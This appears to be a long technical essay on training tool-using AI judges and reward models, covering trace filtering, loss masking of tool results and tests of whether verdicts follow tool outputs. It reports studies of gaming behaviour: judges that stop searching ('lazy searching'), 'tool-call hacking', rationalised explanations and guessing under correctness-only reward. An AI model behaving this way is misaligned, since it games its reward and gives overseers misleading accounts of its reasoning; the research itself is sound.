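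Filtering by the final verdict rewards the whole trace. If a judge makes a pointless search, misreads the result and still picks the better answer, training makes the search and the misreading more probable along with the verdict. Wrong traces have no influence, whereas Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning makes traces that score below their group's average less probable. Training against wrong traces can help. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found that a judge without tools had 67.75% accuracy before training and 67.4% after imitating the surviving traces, while a method that also trained against the wrong traces reached 73.9%.

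Repeating the filter should help if the unsound traces are only guesses, but much less if they follow a bad method that usually works. Each round multiplies the ratio of unsound to sound traces by q/p. If the student reproduced the surviving mixture exactly each time, the share of guesses would fall from 40% to 26%, then 16%, then 9%. If the unsound traces instead relied on a clue that is right 86% of the time, their share would still be 33% after three rounds.

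Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that bad methods that usually reach the right verdict are a real problem. Wang and colleagues trained a judge without tools and rewarded it only for its verdicts. The share of experts' reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25% to 21% on general prompts and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the judge's own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A second judge, also rewarded for matching the experts' reasons, earned nearly the same reward for its verdicts during training. The verdict reward therefore gave the first judge little incentive to keep making careful comparisons.

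### The judge that stopped searching

A judge can also save effort by not using its tools. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature to assess long, factual answers. They rewarded the judge for the right verdict, and added a reward for choosing suitable tools only if the verdict was right.

Without the reward for using tools, the judge wrote shorter responses, avoided searching and predicted the better answer directly. The paper calls this "lazy searching" and reports a noticeable drop in performance, but gives no figure. When using suitable tools was rewarded even after a wrong verdict, the judge searched far too much.

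It isn't obvious why the first judge stopped searching, since a search that improves the verdict should earn more reward. Perhaps a small model searches badly at first. If its searches make its verdicts worse more often than better, direct predictions earn more reward early in training, and the model stops searching before it has learned to do it well. The training pairs may also have encouraged this. Hu and colleagues made each pair by having a language model answer a question once with a reference document and once without it, and a judge might learn to recognise the better-informed answer by its style.

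This result applies only in part to filtering. One round of filtering can change the proportions of a teacher's traces, but it can't eliminate a habit. Suppose the teacher searches in half of its traces and is right 60% of the time when it searches and 70% when it does not. Filtering then reduces the share of traces with searches from 50% to 46%. If searching makes the teacher more accurate, filtering raises that share. The second case probably applies to a capable teacher such as Gemini on tasks that need exact calculation.

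TIR-Judge-Zero is closer to Hu and colleagues' experiment. Its training repeats the cycle, includes reinforcement learning, and favors the traces with the fewest calls. Its reward penalizes using a tool badly or on the wrong subjects, but gives no credit for using one. I would therefore look for lazy judging there first, although Xu and colleagues' tasks, such as counting words or checking sums, give a judge more incentive to keep using its tools.

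### Swapping the answers

A simple improvement is to have the teacher judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and keep its traces only if both verdicts are right. Independent guesses pass this test a quarter of the time, compared with half for a single verdict. If sound traces give the same verdict in both orders, the share of kept traces that are unsound falls from 26% to 15% in the running example. A judge that always picks the first answer never passes, because it is wrong in one of the two orders.

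Li, Liu and colleagues show how much a stricter test of this kind can remove. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objective labels, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time on knowledge questions and 52% on reasoning questions, averaged over both orders. It was right in both orders on only 36% of all pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in both orders on 82%, so the test would remove far fewer of a strong teacher's traces.

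Swapping the order of the answers doesn't detect a judge's reliance on clues that move with the answer, such as length. A judge that prefers longer answers will prefer the same one in either position. On hard pairs, Llama-3.3-70B was right on both the plain and the reworded version 74% of the time, but this fell to 32% when the second version instead made the wrong answer twice as long. The test also can't be used on a model like Themis, which scores one answer at a time.

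### Checking the reasons

A more direct remedy is to check the trace step by step. A second model could check whether each tool call is relevant to the question, whether the judge read the result correctly, and whether the verdict follows. Checking only whether the verdict follows would not be enough, because judges can write coherent arguments for wrong verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), two annotators read judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and tried to infer which answer each one favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they could still infer it from 87% of the rationales. A coherent rationale is therefore weak evidence that a correct verdict was more than luck.

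Checking a rationale is easier when the developer knows what the judge should have found. Li, Liu and colleagues gave the model that checked rationales a description of the planted error. In a sample of 120 rationales, the human reviewer agreed with all 42 of the model's acceptances and 68 of its 78 rejections. This pattern is useful for a filter because losing a few good traces does less harm than keeping bad ones. However, the reviewer could see the model's decisions and may have agreed too readily. The wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote on request for TARA would also suit this approach. If GPT-4 had recorded each error when writing the answer, a filter could have required the rationale to mention that error.

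For ordinary preference pairs, developers need human reasons to compare with the judge's. Wang and colleagues split experts' comments into separate points, used a language model to match them one-to-one with the judge's reasons, and multiplied the result by the reward for the verdict. This raised the share of experts' reasons recovered from 25% to 37% on general prompts and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, which the training did not cover, the gain was only about one percentage point. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so the reward still has to depend partly on the verdict.

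*Toolformer*, a 2023 method from Meta for teaching language models to use tools, filters tool calls without labels or human-written reasons. The model inserts possible calls into ordinary text, runs them, and measures how well it predicts the next words in three cases: with the call and its result, with the call alone, and with no call. A call stays in the training data only if its result lowers the prediction loss by at least a set amount compared with the better of the other two cases.

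A developer could adapt this test to judging by replacing the next words with the correct verdict. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.55 without the tool result and 0.97 with it. The loss, −log of the probability, falls from 0.60 to 0.03, so the filter keeps the call. An irrelevant search would leave the loss about the same, so the filter would remove it. But the filter would also remove a check that confirms a verdict the judge already gave a high probability, because the loss would barely change. The judge should still make some of those checks, because there is no way to tell in advance which of its high-probability verdicts are wrong.

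### Repairing traces

Discarding bad traces also loses examples on the questions a teacher finds hardest. In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) try to repair the bad traces instead. Their method, AutoTraj, trains problem solvers, not judges, to use code and search. They had a model write two traces for each of 10,000 questions. Only 8,413 of the 20,000 traces reached the right answer, and 5,938 of those also passed a quality score. A larger model then rewrote the other 14,062 traces, and 7,178 of the rewrites passed. These repaired traces make up more than half of the 13,116 in the final training set.

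The quality score gives 40% of the weight to confidence, 30% to length and 30% to avoiding repetition, so it has little to do with whether a trace is sound. A trace gets no credit for confidence if it contains words such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck". Its score is then at most 0.6, below the threshold of 0.86, so one such word makes it fail. This seems a poor rule to borrow for judges, because they should recheck their work.

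The benefit of repair was also small. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the average over four benchmarks was 28.84 with repaired traces and 28.77 without them, a difference Gong and colleagues call significant. The average slightly understates the benefit, because repair helped by 0.3 to 1.8 points on three of the benchmarks, and the loss on the fourth came from a single question out of 30.

Repair is harder to justify for a judge than for a solver. A solver that learns its answer is wrong still has to find the right one. When a judge has chosen between two answers, telling the repairer that the verdict was wrong also reveals the correct label, so the repairer is justifying a given verdict, as a teacher would. A developer would need one of the checks on reasoning to tell whether the repair had worked.

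## What the student is trained to copy

A trace that passes the filter contains text from more than one source. In the record about 3 May 2004, for example, the teacher's side supplied the thought, the call and the rationale, and the calendar returned "Monday". Developers have to decide which parts of the trace the student should learn to produce, and whether the student should give its verdict in words or as a number.

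### The Themis loss, term by term

Li and colleagues train Themis on several losses added together:

total loss = ranking loss + α × ( Σ [ call loss + β × result loss ] + ω × rationale loss )

The Σ runs over the tool calls in the trace. The ranking loss is the same pairwise loss used to train a plain reward model. The others are ordinary next-token losses, each summing −log p over the tokens in one part of the trace, where p is the probability the student assigned to the token that came next. The call loss covers the thought and the tool call, the result loss covers the text the tool returned, and the rationale loss covers the passage evaluating the result.

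Suppose the student has read the calendar call for 3 May 2004 and gives "Monday" a probability of 0.2. If β = 1, that token adds 1.61 to the loss and training raises its probability, but if β = 0, it adds nothing. The student reads "Monday" before the rationale in both cases, so β only controls whether it learns to predict the result. Similarly, ω controls whether it learns to predict the rationale, and both switches are either 0 or 1.

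The Themis experiments set the weight α to 1. Setting it to 0 leaves only the ranking loss, so the model isn't trained to write tool calls. In that case, Li and colleagues have the model score the question and answer directly, without a trace, which makes it a plain reward model.

Removing the trace is a separate change from removing the loss on it. A model with α = 0 could still read a tool result fetched by another program and learn to use it in scoring. Themis and the plain model therefore differ both in what they learn to write and in what they can read before scoring. None of the settings that Li and colleagues list separates these two differences, so Themis's gain over the plain model might come largely from having the tool result.

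### Giving a number or writing a verdict

Themis has two output layers on top of one network. The language layer generates the thought, the tool call and the rationale, and the score layer then outputs the reward score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls such models "generative RMs with scalar outputs".

The same design works without tools. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 models to write a critique of an answer and then score it. They also added a weighted next-token loss to a ranking loss. They kept the next-token loss while training the score layer so that the model could still write critiques. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, the critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.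 Some of the benefit of a trace may therefore come from writing it rather than from the tool.

A judge trained only on text has no score layer. The judge from Xu and colleagues writes its verdict between tags, and supervised fine-tuning treats that verdict like any other token. In a trace of 400 tokens with a one-token verdict, the verdict supplies one of 400 terms in the loss, so the student may reduce its loss more by matching Gemini's phrasing than by choosing the right answer. The filter before fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning after it favor correct verdicts. Themis's supervised training does this too, because its ranking loss acts directly on the score.

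Developers can change this balance. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training system for tool-using agents, gives reasoning a weight of 1, tool calls 2 and tool results 0. Tool calls get double weight because a malformed call does more harm than imprecise prose. Developers could use the same method to give a judge's verdict extra weight.

The separate score layer also has a drawback, since Themis can give a low score after a favourable rationale. A written verdict is unlikely to contradict the reasoning before it, because the same language head generates both.

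Written verdicts are harder to use as rewards. If a judge gives two answers 7 out of 10 each, the scores don't rank them, and Xu and colleagues count such a tie as a wrong verdict. When a judge names a winner instead, researchers often use its probability for the winning token as the reward. But after the judge has written a paragraph arguing that answer A is better, its probability for "A" may be close to 1 whether A is slightly or far better.

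*RRC* measures this drawback. Its experiments trained a scoring model and a text-writing model from the same three-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The text-writing model ranked answers much better on two benchmarks, but most of that advantage disappeared when each model supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. To fix this, the paper has the judge compare sampled answers with one another and rewards each answer by its number of wins. With this change, the trained chatbot's result on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. A judge that uses tools would have to run them for many of those comparisons, whereas Themis needs one trace per answer.

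In a comparison reported in *GRAM*, the scoring model did better on test data similar to its training data, while the text-writing model did better on data that differed. The two comparisons, neither of which involved tools, suggest that a score layer suits a reward model with a narrow, stable task and that a written verdict is better when prompts will vary widely.

### Switching off parts of the loss

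Li and colleagues tested the result loss and the rationale loss by turning each one off in a model trained on all the tools. The last column below combines their figures for the seven other categories, weighted by the number of test items.

| Training loss | All test items | Chained calendar and weather questions | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 93.31% | 99.31% | 92.7% |
| No loss on tool results (β = 0) | 90.90% | 73.51% | 92.8% |
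| No loss on the rationale (ω = 0) | 89.31% | 68.72% | 91.5% |

The overall gain from training on tool results comes entirely from the chained questions, which ask for the weather some number of days after a date. The full model ranks about 37 more of the 144 chained questions in the test set correctly than the model without the result loss. On the other 1,325 items, the model without that loss does very slightly better. The rationale loss helps a little on the other items, but about three quarters of its effect comes from the chained questions.

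On these questions, the student has to copy the date returned by the calendar into its call to the weather tool. Perhaps practice at predicting the date makes it better at passing the date on. Li and colleagues do not explain the drop, which is oddly large. The plain Vicuna reward model, with no tools, got 81.25% of the chained questions right, more than either reduced version. That looks more like a failure in the second call than a loss of useful knowledge.

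Scores on chained questions also vary widely with the training method. When Li and colleagues used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.33% and the 33-billion-parameter model scored 99.30%. Only 432 training items teach this skill. A student seems either to learn it or not, and any change to the training could affect which happens.

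A second experiment, in which each model learned a single tool, provides somewhat broader support for the result loss. Dropping the loss lowered accuracy from 76.12% to 64.48% on Google Search and from 95.07% to 90.49% on WikiSearch. The benefit did not carry over to ordinary chatbot comparisons. On 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, Themis scored 55.00% with the result loss and 55.83% without it. After fine-tuning on 500 more examples, it scored 70.00% with the loss and 71.67% without it. Each of these gaps amounts to three pairs at most.

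Li and colleagues take the drop in the rationale experiment as proof that step-by-step reasoning helps, but it could also have another cause. If the rationales stayed in the training text while the student had no practice writing them, the score layer was trained on GPT-4's rationales but then used with rationales the student had never been trained to write. A fairer test would remove the rationale from both training and use.

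### The disagreement over tool results

Xu and colleagues mask the interpreter's output in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas Themis does not mask it. The judge still reads the output, but none of the output's tokens count towards the loss. Xu and colleagues are concerned that the judge would otherwise memorise particular outputs, and they write that masking makes training more stable.

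For reinforcement learning, the mathematics favours masking. The probability of a complete trace is a product of two factors:

π(trace) = P(text the student wrote) × P(results the tool returned)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The student's weights affect only the first term, since the tool returns the same output for the same call regardless of the weights. The second term therefore has a gradient of zero, so a correct update includes no term that raises or lowers the probability of the tool's tokens. If a program treats those tokens as if the student had written them, it raises their probability after a right verdict and lowers it after a wrong one.

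*ReToolSQL* (2026), which is about models that query databases, gives this reason for masking and adds that a model trained on returned rows would memorise the database. In *Tool-Star* (2025), removing the mask from a three-billion-parameter model that used several tools made its reward collapse to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings for a single tool and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

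Supervised fine-tuning is different because the tool result is a true example of what follows a call, so it is reasonable to train the student to predict it too. How much this helps depends on the tool. Calendar results teach a general skill, because the student can learn to work out a weekday from a date. Weather results mainly train it to memorize, since it has no way to work out the humidity in Beijing on a day in June 2023. With a Python program that counts letters, the student practises guessing a count that the interpreter would have given exactly.

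A student trained to predict tool results may write one itself instead of calling the tool. If the surrounding software stops the student at the end of each call and inserts the real output, the student cannot write a false one there. But it could still skip the call and write "3 May 2004 was a Monday" in its opening thought. That date is correct, but the same habit would produce a confident error on a date the student had not learned.

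The most careful comparison used agents that operate a computer terminal. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on 50,000 traces, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version with the output masked and another to predict it. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which excluded terminal output from the loss. The table gives the percentage of 89 test tasks solved in a single attempt.

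| Model | Output masked, before RL | Output predicted, before RL | Output masked, after RL | Output predicted, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Training a model to predict the output did not help before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it helped the smaller model, while the larger model did worse on single attempts but better over many. With 16 attempts at each task, the larger model solved 27.0% of tasks if it had learned to predict the output and 23.6% if it had not, a difference of three tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to predict the output kept using a wider range of commands. They also found that training with the mask left a model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before any fine-tuning.

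The model has to learn from output that matches its commands. When Zhang and colleagues paired each command with output from a different trace, the larger model's single-attempt success rate before reinforcement learning fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. When they instead used production logs clearly unrelated to the command, the rate stayed at 7.9%. The model apparently learned something wrong about what its commands do from results that were plausible but false.

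A judge normally gives one verdict in use, so its accuracy on a single attempt matters most. The evidence on that accuracy is split between the two model sizes. During reinforcement learning, though, a judge learns only from prompts on which some of its attempts succeed, so a wider range of checks could help.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two systems are trained differently. Themis stops after supervised training, where the student can learn to predict tool results, and doing so may help with chained calls. TIR-Judge goes on to reinforcement learning, where the student's update should exclude those results. The student can still be trained separately to predict them during reinforcement learning. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss on the next observation, but keeps it separate from the reward,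 selects which examples it uses and makes it tolerant of noise. For a judge, the safest default is probably to mask results, and to try predicting them only when they are short and can be worked out from the call.

### Learning when to call

Nobody writes the student a rule for when to use a tool. It learns from the word that comes next in the traces, which might begin a tool call or a verdict. Suppose the training set has 100 traces on prompts that look alike to the student, and 70 of them call the calculator. If p is the student's probability of making the call, its average loss on that decision is

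−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

and this is smallest at p = 0.7. The student learns how often the teacher called the tool on prompts of that kind. It does not learn whether the calls were useful, unless the useful ones share some feature it can recognise.

The training set therefore needs examples without calls as well as examples with them, because if all 100 traces call the calculator, the loss is smallest when the student always calls it (p = 1). The variety of prompts also matters. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Xu and colleagues found that training only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other tasks, while a mixture of prompts with and without tool use worked better.

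A weaker student can learn to skip tool calls it needs by copying a teacher that doesn't need them. GPT-4 may skip a search because it can recall who wrote a novel. A student with seven billion parameters can learn to skip the same search without being able to recall the author, and then it guesses whether the answer is right. A filter that checks verdicts keeps the teacher's trace because its verdict is right. One remedy would be to drop the no-call examples that the student gets wrong without a tool.

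Li and colleagues counted Themis's correct and incorrect tool calls after each pass through the training data. The total number of calls rose at first and then fell, while the number of incorrect calls declined gradually. This is consistent with a student that first learns to call tools freely and then drops some of the bad calls. Learning to use tools took longer than learning only to score. The plain Vicuna model peaked after one pass, while Themis was already ahead by then and kept improving with further passes.

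The curves show the number of calls, and a correctly written call can still be unnecessary. Themis also used Google Search more than its other tools, which Li and colleagues compare to people's habit of using search engines. Another possible explanation is that two kinds of search supply 69% of the training items, and a student that copies such data will search often.

### Mistakes that no trace contains

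During supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own, which may contain mistakes. For example, when copying the grape equations into the calculator, it might enter 60 − 12 where the answer had 60 − (2 × 12), and the calculator would return the result of the wrong calculation. A careful judge would notice the mistake and call the tool again, but the student can only have learned to do this if some trace showed it.

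Such mistakes build up over a long trace. If the student makes an error on 5% of its tool calls but always recovers, a trace with three calls contains 0.15 bad calls on average. If the first error also spoils every later call, the average is 0.29. With 30 calls, the averages are 1.5 and 15.1. When errors are rare, the number of bad calls grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trace if the student recovers, and to the square of the length if it doesn't.

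Judges' traces fall at the short end of this range because the cleaning rules in TARA and TIR-Judge limit each trace to three rounds or calls. The problem is therefore milder for a judge than for an agent that works through dozens of commands. It matters most for chained questions, where one call supplies the argument for the next. Themis was most fragile on these questions.

Filtering removes some useful examples. A rule against crashed code, for example, discards any trace in which the teacher's first program crashed and its second one worked, even though such traces show how to recover from an error. In the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list error recovery among the skills that fixed training examples often fail to teach, and give this as a reason for the move to reinforcement learning.

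Developers can add failures on purpose. Li and colleagues randomly deleted the tool result in 1% of cases during training so that Themis would learn to judge when a service was down. This prepares the student for a missing result, but a wrong result that looks normal, such as the weather for the wrong city, is harder to handle.

The same mismatch affects the score layer, which learns from the teacher's traces but then has to score the student's. To deal with this, Ankner and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on critiques from a much larger Llama model, then had it write its own critiques of the training answers and trained the score layer on those. They found this second stage essential, both for ranking pairs and for choosing the best of several answers. For Themis, the equivalent would be to have the student write and run its own checks on all 27,208 training answers. That would teach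 the score layer to allow for the student's mistakes but would not stop the student from making them.

The student needs feedback on its own calls to make fewer mistakes. Xu and colleagues report that the syntax-error rate in generated code was 3.65% for TIR-Judge-Distill, which started from Gemini's traces, 1.20% for TIR-Judge-Zero, which learned only from its own attempts, and 4.95% for the untrained Qwen model with the same tool. Both trained versions went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation. It does suggest that copying Gemini first gave the student no lasting advantage in avoiding syntax errors.

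## Whether the verdict depends on what the tool returns

A student can call the calendar correctly, read "Monday", write a rationale about it, and still base its score on the answer's wording. If the wording holds enough clues, accuracy on ordinary test pairs would not reveal this. The direct test is to change the tool result while keeping the prompt, answers and call the same, and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

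For the question about 3 May 2004, this gives four cases. The table shows the scores from a judge that follows the calendar.

| Answer being judged | Calendar returns "Monday" | Calendar returns "Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | High | Low |
| Friday | Low | High |

A judge that relies on wording, or on its own memory of the date, gives each answer the same score in both columns. When the calendar works, this judge and one that uses the calendar's output both rank the pair correctly, so only the right-hand column shows the difference between them.

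Most judges' verdicts probably depend partly on the tool result. Suppose the "Monday" answer scores 5 points more than the "Friday" answer when the calendar returns "Monday", and 3 points less when it returns "Friday". Half the difference between the two score gaps, 5 and −3, is the part that depends on the tool result, (5 − (−3)) / 2 = 4. Half their sum is the part that stays the same, (5 + (−3)) / 2 = 1.

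### From "Sunny" to "Raining"

Li and colleagues ran a version of this test on Themis. They took items that Themis had judged correctly, changed the tool results, and measured accuracy again. In their example, the question is about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, and the right answer and the tool result are both "Sunny". They changed the result to "Raining", which made "Sunny" the wrong answer. They report "only a marginal decrease in accuracy", without a figure, and conclude that Themis's predictions closely follow the tool results.

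That conclusion holds only if they measured accuracy against the reversed labels. If they used the original labels, a small decrease in accuracy would mean that Themis still preferred "Sunny" after reading "Raining", which is the failure the test should detect. They write that the change turned the answer into a negative one, so they probably reversed the labels.

If so, the test is good evidence for weather questions. Every selected item started out correct, so the accuracy of a judge that ignored the results would have fallen from 100% to zero. Selecting only correctly ranked pairs also makes little difference here, because Themis ranked all the weather pairs correctly. It matters much more for Google Search, where the version trained on all the tools ranked only 65% of pairs correctly. Dropping the other 35% removes the cases in which Themis is most likely to have misread or ignored a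 result.

Li and colleagues do not report which tools they tested, how many items they used, or whether Themis wrote a new rationale after each change. The altered result has to match the answer that was originally wrong, or neither ranking is correct. For example, if that answer was "Cloudy", a result of "Raining" makes both answers wrong.

### Missing and irrelevant results

Li and colleagues also claim that Themis can handle tool failures. They attribute this partly to deleting 1% of tool results during training, which is about 270 deletions per pass through the data if each trace has one call.

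Training examples keep their labels even when the tool's result is missing. On a weather item, the wording is then almost the only evidence, so these examples train the score layer to use clues in the wording. If a clue identifies the right answer 86% of the time, the ranking loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.86 / 0.14), or about 1.8. Without any clue, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. With results missing from 1% of examples, this training probably has little effect on verdicts when a result is present.

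Training can encourage search agents to guess. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded only for exactly correct answers. On questions whose key evidence the experimenters had deleted, the model declined to answer 47% of the time before training and 3–14% afterwards. Under this scheme, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining, and a judge that must always name a winner does not have the option to decline.

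The Themis paper illustrates its claim with the traces about the Chinese writing system and the fight-or-flight response, in which Themis rejected both answers although the searches had returned nothing useful. In the second trace, Themis described the search result as inconclusive and scored the answer −2.45 because it explained the fight-or-flight response without addressing why staying calm might work better. Both verdicts are reasonable, but neither search result gave Themis a reason to accept the answer. The test would have been harder if the first search had returned a page that called Standard Mandarin a writing system.

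### When a judge should overrule the tool

Li and colleagues attribute these verdicts to the rationale stage, which they describe as "self-reflection instead of listening to the results of the tool". They therefore praise Themis both for following altered results and for not depending on results. These claims are compatible only if Themis can distinguish reliable results from unreliable ones.

How much a result should count depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a judge's own knowledge puts the odds that an answer is right at 9 to 1, and the tool then contradicts the answer. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

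9 × P(contradiction if the answer is right) / P(contradiction if the answer is wrong)

A calculator might contradict 1% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. If it contradicts an answer, the probability that the answer is right drops to about 9%, and the judge should reject it. A poor search might contradict 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After a contradiction from that search, the probability is still about 82%, and the judge should accept the answer.

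A student can only learn these rates from traces that include wrong results, and TARA has few such traces. It has none for weather and calendar items, where the tools themselves supplied the labels.

Filtering makes traces with misleading tool results rarer. Suppose 200 of 10,000 traces contain a misleading result and the teacher overrules it in 50. If the filter keeps those 50 and 95% of the other 9,800 traces, the share with a misleading result falls from 2% to about 0.5%. The 50 that remain end in the right verdict, but in some of them the teacher may have ignored the result and reached that verdict by luck.

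*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) measured what happens when models trust tools too much. Tao and Yin altered the results of successful data-analysis calls but left the source tables intact. In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the altered result gave that figure for Store A. Across three agent frameworks running a GPT model, success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, although most of the tables had only a handful of rows, which the agent could have read. A second attempt helped when the later results were unaltered, but when Tao and Yin altered those too, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. A judge may therefore gain nothing by repeating a call to the same faulty tool.

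### Judges that prefer their own knowledge

The closest experiment on judges uses a reference answer in place of a tool result. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 language models to grade answers against a supplied reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong one and wrote answers to match each version, which gives the same four cases as the calendar table. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with swapped references drawn at random from other questions.

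| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

The largest losses came on answers that matched the swapped reference, which judges often rejected. But a judge that rejected every answer would still score 50%, so Llama, at 36.2%, must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

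The cause seems to be the judges' own knowledge. When the swapped reference matched what a judge had already learned, the loss almost disappeared. It was also small for facts that change quickly. The weather changes quickly, and Vicuna is unlikely to have memorised it for a particular day, so the "Sunny" example is close to the easiest case. The WikiSearch items would be harder, because the plain Vicuna model ranked about 93% of them correctly without searching. Themis could ignore the search results there and lose almost no accuracy.

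Asking for written reasoning did not reliably help. It reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 22.0 to 17.8 points when the swapped references were plausible, but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 points when they were random. Some of this resistance to the swapped references would be sensible outside the experiment, since a random reference can be absurd and a good judge should doubt a tool that returns an absurd answer.

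Small models also differ in how often they ignore what a tool returns. In 750 tasks from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), tools returned values that contradicted what a model had probably memorised. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool but left the result out of its answer on 30.4% of tasks, compared with 5.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of base model may therefore matter as much as the traces.

Judges can also rely too much on a tool's output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) kept false answers fixed and changed only the wording of the tool output. In one case, a search of a historical archive returned 20 of 4,772 matching documents, but its output read "Found 20 document(s)". Across three kinds of omission, three models accepted the false answers all 90 times, and they rejected all 90 when the output included the missing information.

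Those verdicts clearly depended on the tool's text. The models were also following instructions, because the prompt asked whether the output supported the answer. In a separate check, Jeffries gave the models the missing facts alongside the incomplete output. They still accepted 61% of false answers when asked whether the answers were supported, but none when asked whether the answers were correct. The question a judge is asked therefore affects how it weighs a tool result against other evidence.

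### Calls that help without their results

Calling a tool can change a model's verdict even when the content the tool returns has no effect. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering. They replaced every crop with one from a random part of the same image. Accuracy on one benchmark went from 83.3% to 83.8% for one model, DeepEyes, and from 87.8% to 23.6% for another, Mini-o3. Mini-o3's accuracy fell partly because it kept requesting crops until it had no calls left, but it still did much worse when forced to answer.

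In a finer test, Wang, Peng and colleagues kept everything up to and including one tool call the same, then inserted either the crop the model had requested or a random one. They measured how much each crop changed the right option's lead in probability over its strongest rival. For DeepEyes, the lead grew by 0.412 with the requested crop and 0.359 with the random one, so only 0.053 came from what the requested crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain came from what the requested crop showed.

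A judge could develop the DeepEyes habit by becoming more confident after any tool call, whatever the tool returns. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of behaviour "tool-call hacking" when it earns reward in training. They argue that search is more vulnerable to it than code, because a program's output is often the answer itself, whereas a model has to work out what a search result implies. If they are right, the search items that dominate TARA need the altered-result test most.

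Ma and colleagues also turn the test into a training reward. The model outputs a yes-or-no judgment of whether the evidence it cites is helpful, and the software then damages that evidence. If the model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6, and if the probability does not change, the reward is zero. Developers could do something similar with demonstrations by altering the result in a trace, reversing the label and having the teacher write a new rationale. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on conflicts of this kind, though they did not try it.

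### Whether the rationale gives the real reason

Even if the verdict depends on the tool result, the rationale may misdescribe how. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call an explanation rationalised when it cites features that did not cause the decision. They had judges compare summaries and changed only the labels naming each summary's source. The judges' choices and explanations both shifted with the labels. The judges did better when they first wrote notes with quoted evidence, could not edit them afterwards, and scored from the notes alone.

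Themis does not score from its rationale alone, so the score and the rationale can disagree. *AJ-Bench* (2026) records a mismatch in a judge with tools. The task was to rename a file. The judge searched for the new file, found that it did not exist and wrote that the task had not been done, but the recorded verdict was a pass, possibly because the judge ran out of tokens or the software read the wrong line.

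Written reasoning seems to affect the verdicts of weaker judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing it made Qwen3-30B much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few stronger models stayed stable or improved slightly. A developer can also make the verdict depend more on the judge's findings by having a program derive it from them. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), this kind of arrangement nearly closed the gap between models' intermediate findings and their final decisions on other tasks.

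To test a rationale directly, one can keep the tool result and replace the rationale with one that argues the opposite. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of altering a reasoning step as

log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | altered reasoning)

For a judge, the measure uses the verdict in place of the answer. If the verdict's probability falls from 0.97 to 0.60, the measure is 0.48. If it stays at 0.97, the measure is zero, which means that rationale had no influence on the verdict.

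### A test that would settle the matter

A full test of Themis would use every test pair for each tool, including the pairs Themis gets wrong. The tester would keep the tool call the same, insert one of four results after it, and let the model write a new rationale and score.

| Inserted result | What a good judge does |
|---|---|
| The real result | Ranks the right answer higher |
| A plausible result that supports the other answer | Reverses the ranking |
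| Nothing, or a realistic result about something else | Gives similar scores, unless it has other grounds |
| A false result that other evidence in the trace contradicts | Keeps the ranking, or checks again |

The second and fourth rows need to be read together, because a judge can pass the second by accepting whatever its tools return and the fourth by ignoring them.

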